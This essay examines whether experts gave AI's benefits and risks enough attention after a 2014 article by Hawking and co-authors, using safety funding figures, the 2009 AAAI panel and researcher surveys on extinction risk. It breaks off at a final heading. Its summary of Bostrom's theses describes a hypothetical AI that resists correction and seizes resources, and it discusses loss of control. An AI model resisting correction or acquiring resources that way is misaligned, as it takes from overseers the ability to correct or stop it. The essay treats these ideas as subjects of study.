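# Whether Experts Have Given AI's Benefits and Risks the Attention Their Stakes Warrant

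## The 2014 claim that experts were not doing enough

In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in a short article that artificial intelligence (AI) could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that experts were doing little serious research on how to achieve the best outcome and avoid the worst. Whether they were right depends on four separate questions: how much work was under way, how large the benefits and dangers are, whether starting research early can change them, and what the researchers would otherwise have been doing.

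The release of the film *Transcendence*, with Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman, prompted the article, which warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. It went online the film's opening weekend, in a version that also circulated as HuffPost's *Beware of Super Machines* (2014). The Independent published a lightly edited version in May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*.

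The 2014 article begins with recent successes (self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show Jeopardy!, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana) and treats them as symptoms of an arms race among technology companies. It then argues that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, so machines that magnify it might help to end war, disease and poverty. According to the article, success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

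They sorted those risks by how soon they might arise. In the near term, armies were considering weapons that choose and attack their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. Further ahead, they saw no physical law that forbids machines from outperforming the human brain, and they borrowed the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smarter than people could design a still smarter one, and so on. They wrote that the effects of AI depend at first on who controls it, and in the long run on whether anyone can control it.

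The article argued that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here" and leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how it was responding to AI. It named four non-profit institutes as exceptions: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark and four others had founded that March. The April version had described the institutes as "small", but the May version omitted the word.

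Of the four authors, only Russell worked on AI, so only he had professional knowledge of what AI researchers were or were not studying. He was a professor at Berkeley and had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig of Google. The other three were physicists whose names drew readers. Hawking was famous for his work on black holes, Wilczek had a Nobel prize for work on the strong nuclear force, and Tegmark taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

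They also had ties to the groups they praised. The University of Cambridge (2014) listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board in its notice of the article. According to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, Hawking, Russell and Wilczek served on the advisory board of Tegmark's new institute, so all four authors were connected to it. The institute did not officially launch until 24 May (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). These ties don't make the claim false. People who advise the few groups in a field are well placed to know how few there are, though they also have an interest in seeing the field grow. But if one of the four groups listed was barely a month old, there was less finished research behind the list than it suggests.

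### AI in 2014 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

AI was advancing quickly at the time but still had clear limits. Much of the recent progress came from deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. Researchers had struggled with the method for decades until big datasets and cheap video-game processors made it work from about 2010, according to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015). The speed of the change surprised specialists. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years of basic research before they could describe the content of a picture. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top." Another network learned within hours to play Atari video games better than people, using only the screen and the score.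 However, it failed at games that required a long chain of steps, such as fetching a key to unlock a door. Robots were also limited, and could barely open doors.

Few researchers spent much time on what would follow if the field reached its goal. Russell put a section headed "What if we do succeed?" into the first edition of his textbook in 1994 because people in AI weren't really thinking about it, he explained in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He said it was probably just too far away. According to Khatchadourian, after early promises failed and funding dried up, researchers broke the problem into narrow tasks such as vision and speech, and questions about the consequences of full success came to seem distant, even silly. Bostrom told him that academics also avoided the topic because it had belonged to cranks and science fiction, and they did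 not want to be confused with either.

Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, came out that summer and discussed the article's long-term worry at length. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Khatchadourian thought the book brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed at the margins of academic life, but did not think it deeply original. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, judged it clearer and more comprehensive than the earlier conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books.

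The argument rests largely on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could devote itself to counting blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share sub-goals such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, the theses imply that a machine could be dangerous without malice, because if its designers specified its goal slightly wrongly, it would have reason to resist correction and take resources that people need. Bostrom called the task of preventing this the control problem, and he worried that solving it would take longer than building the machine.

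He also offered a rough account of how fast a machine might improve. The rate of growth in its intelligence, *I*, equals the effort going into improvement, *O*, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, *R*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, *O* rises with *I*, and growth can keep accelerating unless *R* rises too. Brundage collected several doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson saw no way for one project to outpace the rest of the world, since intelligence consists of many skills and cannot be improved in any single place. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology drives its rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity might block further progress by both machines and people. These objections weaken the 2014 article less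 than the book, because the article said only that an explosive transition was possible, and its complaint about missing research would stand even if machines overtook people slowly.

### Three claims in one

When Hawking and his co-authors complained in 2014 that "little serious research is devoted to these issues", they combined three claims. The first is that few people were doing such research. The second is that this effort was far too small for the stakes, meaning the size of the possible benefits and harms weighted by how likely they are. The third, which they inferred from the other two, is that experts ought to do more. A reader who expects human-level machines to take a thousand years can accept the first claim but reject the second, while one who thinks nothing useful can be done yet may accept the first two and still reject the third.

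Checking the factual part of the claim requires first deciding what "these issues" are. The phrase may cover everything the article lists, including autonomous weapons and lost jobs, or only the control of machines more capable than people. If it covers everything, the article itself contains counterexamples to the claim, since it cites Human Rights Watch on weapons and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee on work. The narrow reading fits the complaint much better.

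AI safety research, which here means research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, can also be counted narrowly or broadly. A narrow count includes only work explicitly aimed at catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A broad count adds verification (proving that a program meets its specification), security, robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and similar work. Neither count includes capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

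Two more terms describe the most extreme harms. An existential risk, an idea Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The longest-term concern behind the 2014 claim was chiefly loss of control, but the terms are not interchangeable. People might lose control of a system and later recover, or they might destroy themselves with weapons that an obedient system helped them build.

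The comparison between effort and stakes relies mostly on the alien message, which is effective partly because it assumes what critics dispute. The aliens announce that they are coming and roughly when, but there has been no such announcement for superintelligence. The aliens will also come whatever humanity does, whereas people build AI and could choose to build it more slowly or in some other way. The fable that opens Bostrom's book fits the case better. In it, a flock of sparrows sets out to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a protector, but puts off learning how to tame owls until it has found an egg.

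In a set of lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell turned the aliens' message into an email giving 30 to 50 years' warning, to which humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. He used the exchange again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and in 2023, after more than 30,000 people had signed a call to pause the largest AI experiments, he told Time that "humanity returned to the office". With this exchange, Russell accuses people of inattention, which is a different failing from considering the matter and deciding, perhaps wrongly, that preparation can wait.

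The authors start by asking what "the experts" are doing and finish by addressing "all of us", so it is not clear who they thought should do more. Nor do they say what doing more would involve. MIT News summarised the article as a plea to spend more money on studying benefits and risks, although the authors never mention money. Cambridge's notice described it as a call for more research on the possible risks and left out the benefits.

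That omission matters because the 2014 piece ends by talking about reaping the benefits of AI as well as avoiding the risks. Russell makes the same point in his slides, in response to the charge of Luddism. He says the goal is to let AI research continue by making sure its results are beneficial, and that safety should be part of AI as containment is part of fusion research. Large benefits make it more important to get AI right, but they also mean that more is lost when a precaution delays it.

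### The argument as four premises

The authors did not lay out their reasoning formally. With the gaps filled in, it runs:

1. The stakes are very large.
2. Little serious work addresses them.
3. Work done now would improve the outcome.
4. That work is worth more than what it would displace.

The conclusion is that experts should do more of this research. Most of the article is about the size of the stakes. It covers the shortage of research only in one sentence and the alien message analogy. The question of what "we can do now" takes the other two premises for granted.

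A little notation shows how the parts fit. Let *S* be the difference in value between AI turning out well and AI turning out badly. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which some extra research would raise the chance of the good outcome, and let *C* be the value of whatever the same people and money would otherwise have produced. The extra research is worth doing if

Δ*p* × *S* > *C*

Premise 4 states this inequality, and the other three premises are the reasons to believe it. The conclusion does not follow without all four.

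If AI matters about as much as any other useful branch of engineering, *S* is an ordinary number, and four small institutes might be an effort in proportion to the stakes, though what "in proportion" means is disputed. If the stakes are enormous but hundreds of capable groups are already at work, the complaint loses its factual basis, and Δ*p* for one more researcher shrinks because others will have taken up the most promising problems. How little effort a problem receives is usually called its neglectedness, which is used to estimate how much one more unit of effort would add.

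If early work achieves nothing, Δ*p* is zero, and so is the product, however large the stakes. How much progress extra effort would bring is called tractability, and people have been pessimistic about it for opposite reasons. Khatchadourian heard Bostrom complain to an audience at the Royal Society in London that one camp thinks control is hopeless while another expects the problem to be solved automatically, and that both therefore see no need for effort now. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, took a milder position. He had once explored the philosophical questions himself and concluded that they were too remote to think about productively.

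Early work on controlling future machines might also help but take too much effort away from current problems, such as making driverless cars safer or dealing with harms that AI already causes. Some years before the article, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, gathered a group of them at Asilomar in California to consider the field's long-term consequences. They concluded that it was better to focus on near-term concerns because AI was such a remote prospect. Someone who takes that view can accept that the stakes are high, that few people are working on them and that early research would do some good, and still reject the call for more.

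## How much AI safety research was being done around 2014

In 2014, groups that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines spent about $1.75 million, almost all of it on work at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar. It supports the premise that little serious work addressed the stakes, but Farquhar counted narrowly. US government agencies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reliable and secure software, and some of that work also bears on AI safety. The strength of the premise depends on how much of that work counts as AI safety research.

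### The narrow count

Farquhar began with self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation also did other work, he used its mix of projects to estimate the share that concerned AI safety. He tried to record money in the year when people did the work, which could be well after a donor announced a grant, and to avoid counting it twice when one organisation passed it to another. MIRI accounted for about $0.95 million of the 2014 total and FHI for about $0.8 million.

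He left out people who worked on verification, control, auditing or transparency for other reasons, as well as everyone working on near-term AI policy. His figure therefore measures the activity of one community more than the total amount of AI safety research. A computer scientist who spent 2014 making learning systems more predictable would be counted only if someone in that community knew of the work and considered it AI safety.

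The charity evaluator GiveWell drew up a similar list the following year, when it was considering whether philanthropists should fund the area. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) names five organisations: the four institutes from the 2014 article and a project at Stanford. It gives MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and FHI's 2013 budget as about $1 million. It has no figures for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute or the Stanford project, because all three were new.

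The two figures GiveWell gives add up to about $2.2 million, over a quarter more than Farquhar's total. About $0.3 million of the gap arises because GiveWell's figure for MIRI is what donors gave it that year, while Farquhar was trying to measure what it spent. GiveWell's figure for FHI, about £700,000, is the whole institute's budget from a year earlier. Only part of that budget went to AI, because FHI also studied other threats to humanity and broad questions about the long-term future. Once these differences are taken into account, the two sources agree fairly well.

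The two counts are not wholly independent, since both relied on information from the groups they were counting. GiveWell also disclosed that Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, had joined it as an analyst. Still, people actively looking for a large safety programme to fund would have been unlikely to miss one. The 2014 article left out a few small groups that *Timeline of AI safety* includes, namely the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Foundational Research Institute, which launched in 2013, and AI Impacts itself, which launched in 2014. Adding them would hardly change the total. Of the four institutes the article named, only two had substantial AI safety budgets that year, and the Future of Life Institute described itself as run by volunteers.

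Headcounts for 2014 are harder to find than budgets, but the budgets limit how many people the field could have employed. According to Farquhar, MIRI had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million at the end of 2016, the same amount the entire field had spent in 2014. At the same cost per researcher, the field would have employed about seven people in 2014. Academic researchers at FHI may have cost less, but even at half the cost, the money would have paid for only fourteen. These estimates don't include the people who worked unpaid or part-time.

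Retrospective estimates are higher, in the dozens, but can be misleading. A common shortcut is to assume that an organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded. For Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, this counts safety researchers before they were hired. Farquhar put DeepMind's safety team at three or four full-time equivalents (one equals a year of full-time work by one person) at the end of 2016, and most of them had only just arrived.

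The few researchers in the field also worked on a narrow range of problems. FHI concentrated on macrostrategy, its term for large questions about how humanity should handle its future, and did only a little technical work. MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and only later turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. By 2014 its research drew heavily on mathematics and formal logic, with little emphasis on deep learning. GiveWell noted that very little of the attention to these risks came from researchers with substantial expertise in machine learning. So hardly anyone in the narrow count was studying deep learning, which was behind the advances that had prompted the 2014 article.

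### Comparing the total with spending on AI research

There is no reliable figure for what the world spent on AI research in 2014. One useful public number is the budget of the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The division belongs to NSF's computing directorate, which provided about 89 per cent of federal funding for basic computer science research at American universities. According to NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, the division spent $184.87 million in the 2014 fiscal year. Dividing this by Farquhar's total gives

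$184.87 million / $1.75 million ≈ 106

This division of one American agency spent about $106 for every dollar the narrow safety field spent worldwide. In the same year, NSF gave $5 million to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, an MIT centre that studies intelligence in people and machines. That grant was nearly three times what the narrow safety field spent.

The ratio is only a rough guide, because the NSF figure is too large in one respect and too small in another. It is too large because the division funds much besides AI, including data management, computational neuroscience and research on how people use computers, along with machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Of its three programmes, Robust Intelligence is the closest to AI. AI Impacts' page on AI research funding quotes a rough calculation by Muehlhauser and Sinick, who assumed that each programme received about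 a third of the money in 2011. If the same was true in 2014, Robust Intelligence received about $62 million, or 35 times the narrow safety total.

The NSF figure is too small because it leaves out companies, military research and every other country. AI Impacts also reports an estimate by the market research firm CB Insights that investors put about $5 billion into AI startups in 2016, more than eight times as much as in 2012. That implies roughly $600 million in 2012, more than three times the NSF division's budget two years later. Not all of this money was spent on research, since much of it went to firms that applied existing methods to advertising or healthcare. However, the figure omits what Google, Facebook and other large companies spent on their own laboratories.

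Even if Farquhar missed four-fifths of the explicit safety work done in 2014, the true total would be $8.75 million, and the NSF division would still have spent 21 times as much. Explicit work on catastrophic risk was therefore a very small part of what people were doing with AI. This does not show that the safety field was too small, since capabilities research might be more expensive or more useful.

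### What a broad count adds

The comparison looks quite different if it includes mainstream work on reliable software. Several American agencies fund this work and report their spending together through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme. In its budget supplement, NITRD (2015) recorded 2014 spending of $208.4 million on "high confidence software and systems", a category for systems that people must be able to depend on, and another $722.3 million on cybersecurity. NSF's share of the high-confidence category was $87.15 million, according to NSF's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD)*.

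The table shows how much the ratio depends on what counts as AI safety research. The 1 and 10 per cent shares are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real share.

| What counts as AI safety research in 2014 | Total | NSF division's spending per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's narrow count | $1.75 million | $106 |
| Narrow count plus 1% of federal high-confidence research | $3.8 million | $48 |
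| Narrow count plus 10% of federal high-confidence research | $22.6 million | $8 |
| Narrow count plus all of NSF's high-confidence research | $88.9 million | $2.10 |
| Narrow count plus all federal high-confidence research | $210.2 million | $0.90 |
| Narrow count plus all federal high-confidence and cybersecurity research | $932.5 million | $0.20 |

The last two rows would mean that safety research already had a larger budget than NSF's main AI division. That is hard to believe, because the categories include work unrelated to AI safety. NSF's plans for high-confidence research in 2016 included surgical robots, medical devices, smart cities and models of brain function. Some of the robotics may well have been relevant to AI safety, but the plans also included better access to digital records of fossils, which was not. The cybersecurity budget is just as mixed. It paid for tools that would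 let engineers build a secure program together with evidence that it resists attack, which might one day help with AI, but also for cryptography, wireless security and training for security workers.

The money in the two columns also overlaps. NSF reports all of its computing directorate's spending through NITRD, so the $184.87 million used as the figure for AI research is spread across the same categories that supply the safety figures. A grant for making robots safe around people could count in both columns. The lower rows of the table therefore give an upper limit on a broad count, not an estimate of one.

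If just 1 per cent of the federal high-confidence funding went to problems that also arise in advanced AI, including it would more than double the narrow total. At 10 per cent, mainstream researchers would have been doing about twelve times as much relevant work as FHI and MIRI together. The narrow count cannot rule this out, because Farquhar did not try to measure such mainstream work.

How relevant the mainstream work was depends partly on whether its methods carry over to AI. Verification takes a system's specification as given, but researchers also need to know whether the specification is right, a question the Future of Life Institute called validity in its 2015 call for grant proposals. Engineers can often write down what safe behaviour means for a bridge or a pacemaker. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised GiveWell, gave speech transcription as a case where they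 can't. Even if a program transcribed speech almost perfectly, he wrote, it is unclear what formal language could express that property, so a verifier has nothing precise to prove. He added that large systems were extremely hard to verify in any case.

Steinhardt thought the difficulty was worse for goals. Machine learning had made it easy for systems to acquire knowledge, but programmers still wrote nearly all of the systems' goals by hand. The main exception was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do, and Steinhardt called it a very young line of research. The worry in the 2014 article was largely that machines would competently pursue the wrong goal, and existing work on verification only partly addressed that. This is a reason to count some of the high-confidence budget, but much less than all of it.

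Nobody has produced a firm figure between these extremes. Agencies sort grants by programme and application, and a single grant may belong to several programmes, so NSF warns readers not to add up its major investments. Companies rarely publish what they spend on making a product reliable. Relevance is also a matter of judgement, and may become clear only years later, when somebody applies an old method to a new kind of system. Farquhar said he left out mainstream computer science for much the same reasons, because he found its relevance much harder to judge and its budget data much harder to get.

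### What mainstream AI researchers had already considered

Money is an incomplete measure of attention, and leading AI researchers had discussed the long-term questions well before 2014. The meeting at Asilomar that Eric Horvitz organised was part of a longer Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) study that he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni. According to AAAI, their task included reviewing fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines and considering whether guidelines or policies should constrain what autonomous systems do. They worked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met for two days in February 2009.

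Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, but agreed that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Some also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more carefully and work out how different versions might unfold. A second group, which looked at the shorter term, recommended work on machines that can explain their reasoning and on criminal uses of AI, and saw value in smoother transfers of control between people and machines.

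Some two dozen prominent researchers on the panel had thought about the problem and concluded that the most dramatic outcomes were unlikely, so it is not quite right to say that experts had simply ignored it. They suggested explaining to the public why AI scientists felt comfortable. But the panel met for only two days and wrote an interim report, which does not amount to a research programme. Although its members were sceptical about superintelligence, they recommended more work on verifying complex systems, which implied that they thought such research was worthwhile and that the existing work was not enough.

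The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, felt little urgency. They chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. The biologists had just suspended some experiments and needed to decide what to do next, whereas Horvitz and Selman wrote that progress in AI was gradual and that AI researchers themselves found it somewhat disappointing. About five years later, in the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel had found them alarmist. He thought that many researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear, but they still had no consensus on what to do.

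Horvitz wanted something more lasting than a single panel. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme of AI study to Stanford University, which accepted it in June. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a standing committee that would appoint a new panel every five years to assess AI's effects on people and society and publish recommendations. Stanford would keep an archive of the results.

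Horvitz suggested 18 topics, two of which closely match the concerns of the 2014 article. On safety and autonomy, he asked how designers could specify and verify safe behaviour, and whether a system could recognise when it did not know enough to act and ask a person for help. On loss of control, he asked what research would help people understand and address the rise of a dangerous superintelligence. But his emphasis differed from the article's. He thought people were dying because useful AI was slow to reach hospitals and roads, and that this harm would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. He also hoped that study might calm unwarranted fears by showing that some feared outcomes were impossible.

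The Stanford study shows that interest was growing inside the field independently of the article. But it added almost no research in 2014, since it launched that December and published its first report in September 2016. It was also designed to review developments and advise on them, not to solve technical problems. GiveWell looked for engagement from computer scientists and spoke to several senior ones. It concluded that mainstream computer scientists had paid limited attention to potential risks from advanced AI before 2015, apart from some discussions that it found unconvincing.

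The 2014 claim therefore holds if read narrowly, since Farquhar found almost no research on controlling very capable machines outside the institutes that the article had named as exceptions. If "these issues" includes all work on reliable and secure computing, the claim is false, because American agencies alone spent more than $900 million on it in 2014. If the phrase means research to make AI systems in particular more dependable, the claim is plausible, given how poorly existing verification methods suited systems that learn, but no one has the figures to confirm it. The evidence does not support the stronger charge that AI experts had ignored the question altogether, since the AAAI panel had considered loss of control, judged it unlikely, and still asked for some of the research that the four authors found missing five years later.

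## How large AI researchers thought the stakes were

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys expect advanced AI to do humanity more good than harm. In the largest surveys, though, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5 per cent. If that is roughly right, the stakes are very large, as the first premise of the 2014 argument requires. But few of these researchers thought this problem was more worth working on than other problems in AI, so many of them accepted the premise but not the conclusion.

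Surveys can show what AI researchers believed around the time the four authors accused experts of doing too little, and how those beliefs changed afterwards. The answers are guesses about machines that nobody has built, so they cannot establish how large the stakes are.

### Opinion just before the article

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports Michie's result alongside a more detailed survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013.

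Müller and Bostrom approached four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with a human breadth of ability, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist at some point. Each respondent then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table shows the average chance each group gave to the two bad outcomes.

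| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad result. That figure depends heavily on who replied. Conference participants supplied 115 of the 170 answers, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences. Among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors alone, the average falls to about 20 per cent, mostly for outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic.

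People who thought the whole subject misguided may also have declined to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether they differed from the rest, but only three answered. They compared those three with the other respondents only on when HLMI would arrive, so the check can't show whether non-response skewed the risk figures.

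The most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 8 per cent, and the Greek researchers gave it 6 per cent. These numbers are rough, since each group sent fewer than 30 replies and a few very worried people can raise an average. But Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in these two groups did not know them, and the answers suggest that the field did not dismiss the danger as science fiction.

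### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, a sceptic about the long-term questions, wanted to hear from more established researchers. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are recognised for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 (41 per cent) replied.

The poll's respondents read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and answered one question about when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. In MIT Technology Review that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

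In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell argued that a distant danger is not necessarily a small one, and that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the same results could have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

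Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell were right that predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from judging how dangerous it will be, but they somewhat overstated their own evidence. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome, a category that included results that were merely bad on balance as well as existential catastrophe.

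They also offered only an analogy in reply to the 20 fellows who answered "never", an answer that implies superintelligence adds nothing to the stakes. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good reason not to rely on eminent scientists who call something impossible, but it doesn't show that the 20 fellows were wrong.

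Etzioni responded in November. He apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that claims about AI's risk should rest on data. He still presented his poll as such data, but did not explain how a question about timing could measure risk.

### Surveys of conference authors from 2016 to 2023

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers about both timing and outcomes in the same year as Etzioni's poll, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. Few of these researchers had come to the subject through an interest in superintelligence, so the survey avoided the main weakness of Müller and Bostrom's sample.

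Their definition of HLMI was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents collectively gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening within 45 years. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be extremely good, 25 per cent that it would be good, 10 per cent that it would be bad, and 5 per cent that it would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

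Grace repeated the survey with other colleagues in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 they wrote to half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues and offered each participant $50. It received 2,778 replies, about four times as many as the year before, from 15 per cent of the working addresses. In both years they also asked some respondents directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

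| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that HLMI's effect is extremely bad | 2022 | 559 | 14% | 5% |
| Chance that HLMI's effect is extremely bad | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Chance that loss of control of AI causes extinction or similar | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
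| Chance that loss of control of AI causes extinction or similar | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In 2023 about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 per cent chance. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction. The median was 5 per cent among respondents in both universities and industry. It was 9 per cent among those who had thought a lot about the question, although they may have done so because they were already worried.

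Respondents in both years gave a higher probability to human extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction caused by AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is a case of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and the gap in 2023 is probably too large to be due to chance. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Estimates that change when a cause is named are too imprecise to use in a calculation, though the typical answer was well above zero under every wording.

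### Support for more safety research

Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it did at the time. In 2016, 47 per cent of the researchers answered "more" (35 per cent) or "much more" (12 per cent), 41 per cent were content with the existing level, and 11 per cent wanted less. So two years after the article appeared, nearly half agreed with it that society was doing too little.

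In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences a similar question, and the share who wanted more had risen to 68 per cent (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 replied (17 per cent). In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 70 per cent wanted more, only slightly higher than in 2022.

Zhang and colleagues warned that their result might differ from the 2016 one partly because they had changed the definition of AI safety. The 2016 definition covered research aimed primarily at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities, and one of its examples was long-term existential risk. The 2019 definition covered making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Someone who dismissed all talk of extinction could easily want more research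 of the kind described in 2019.

The later survey removes much of this doubt. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the older definition and others a nearly identical one that added work on bias as an example, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but wherever Grace and colleagues checked, authors from the original two conferences held very similar views to everyone else. The rise from 47 to 70 per cent therefore looks like a real change of opinion, at least among researchers who answer surveys. More people were working on AI safety by 2023, so respondents were also asking for an increase from a higher starting level.

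The safety research that respondents supported was broadly defined. Besides existential risk, the 2016 definition covered making algorithms easier for people to interpret, formal verification, and policy research on how to spread the benefits of AI. A respondent could therefore want more safety research without having any interest in superintelligence.

Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that many did think this way. They asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. The top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. The researchers gave less weight than the American public did to keeping AI systems aligned with human values.

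### An important problem that could wait

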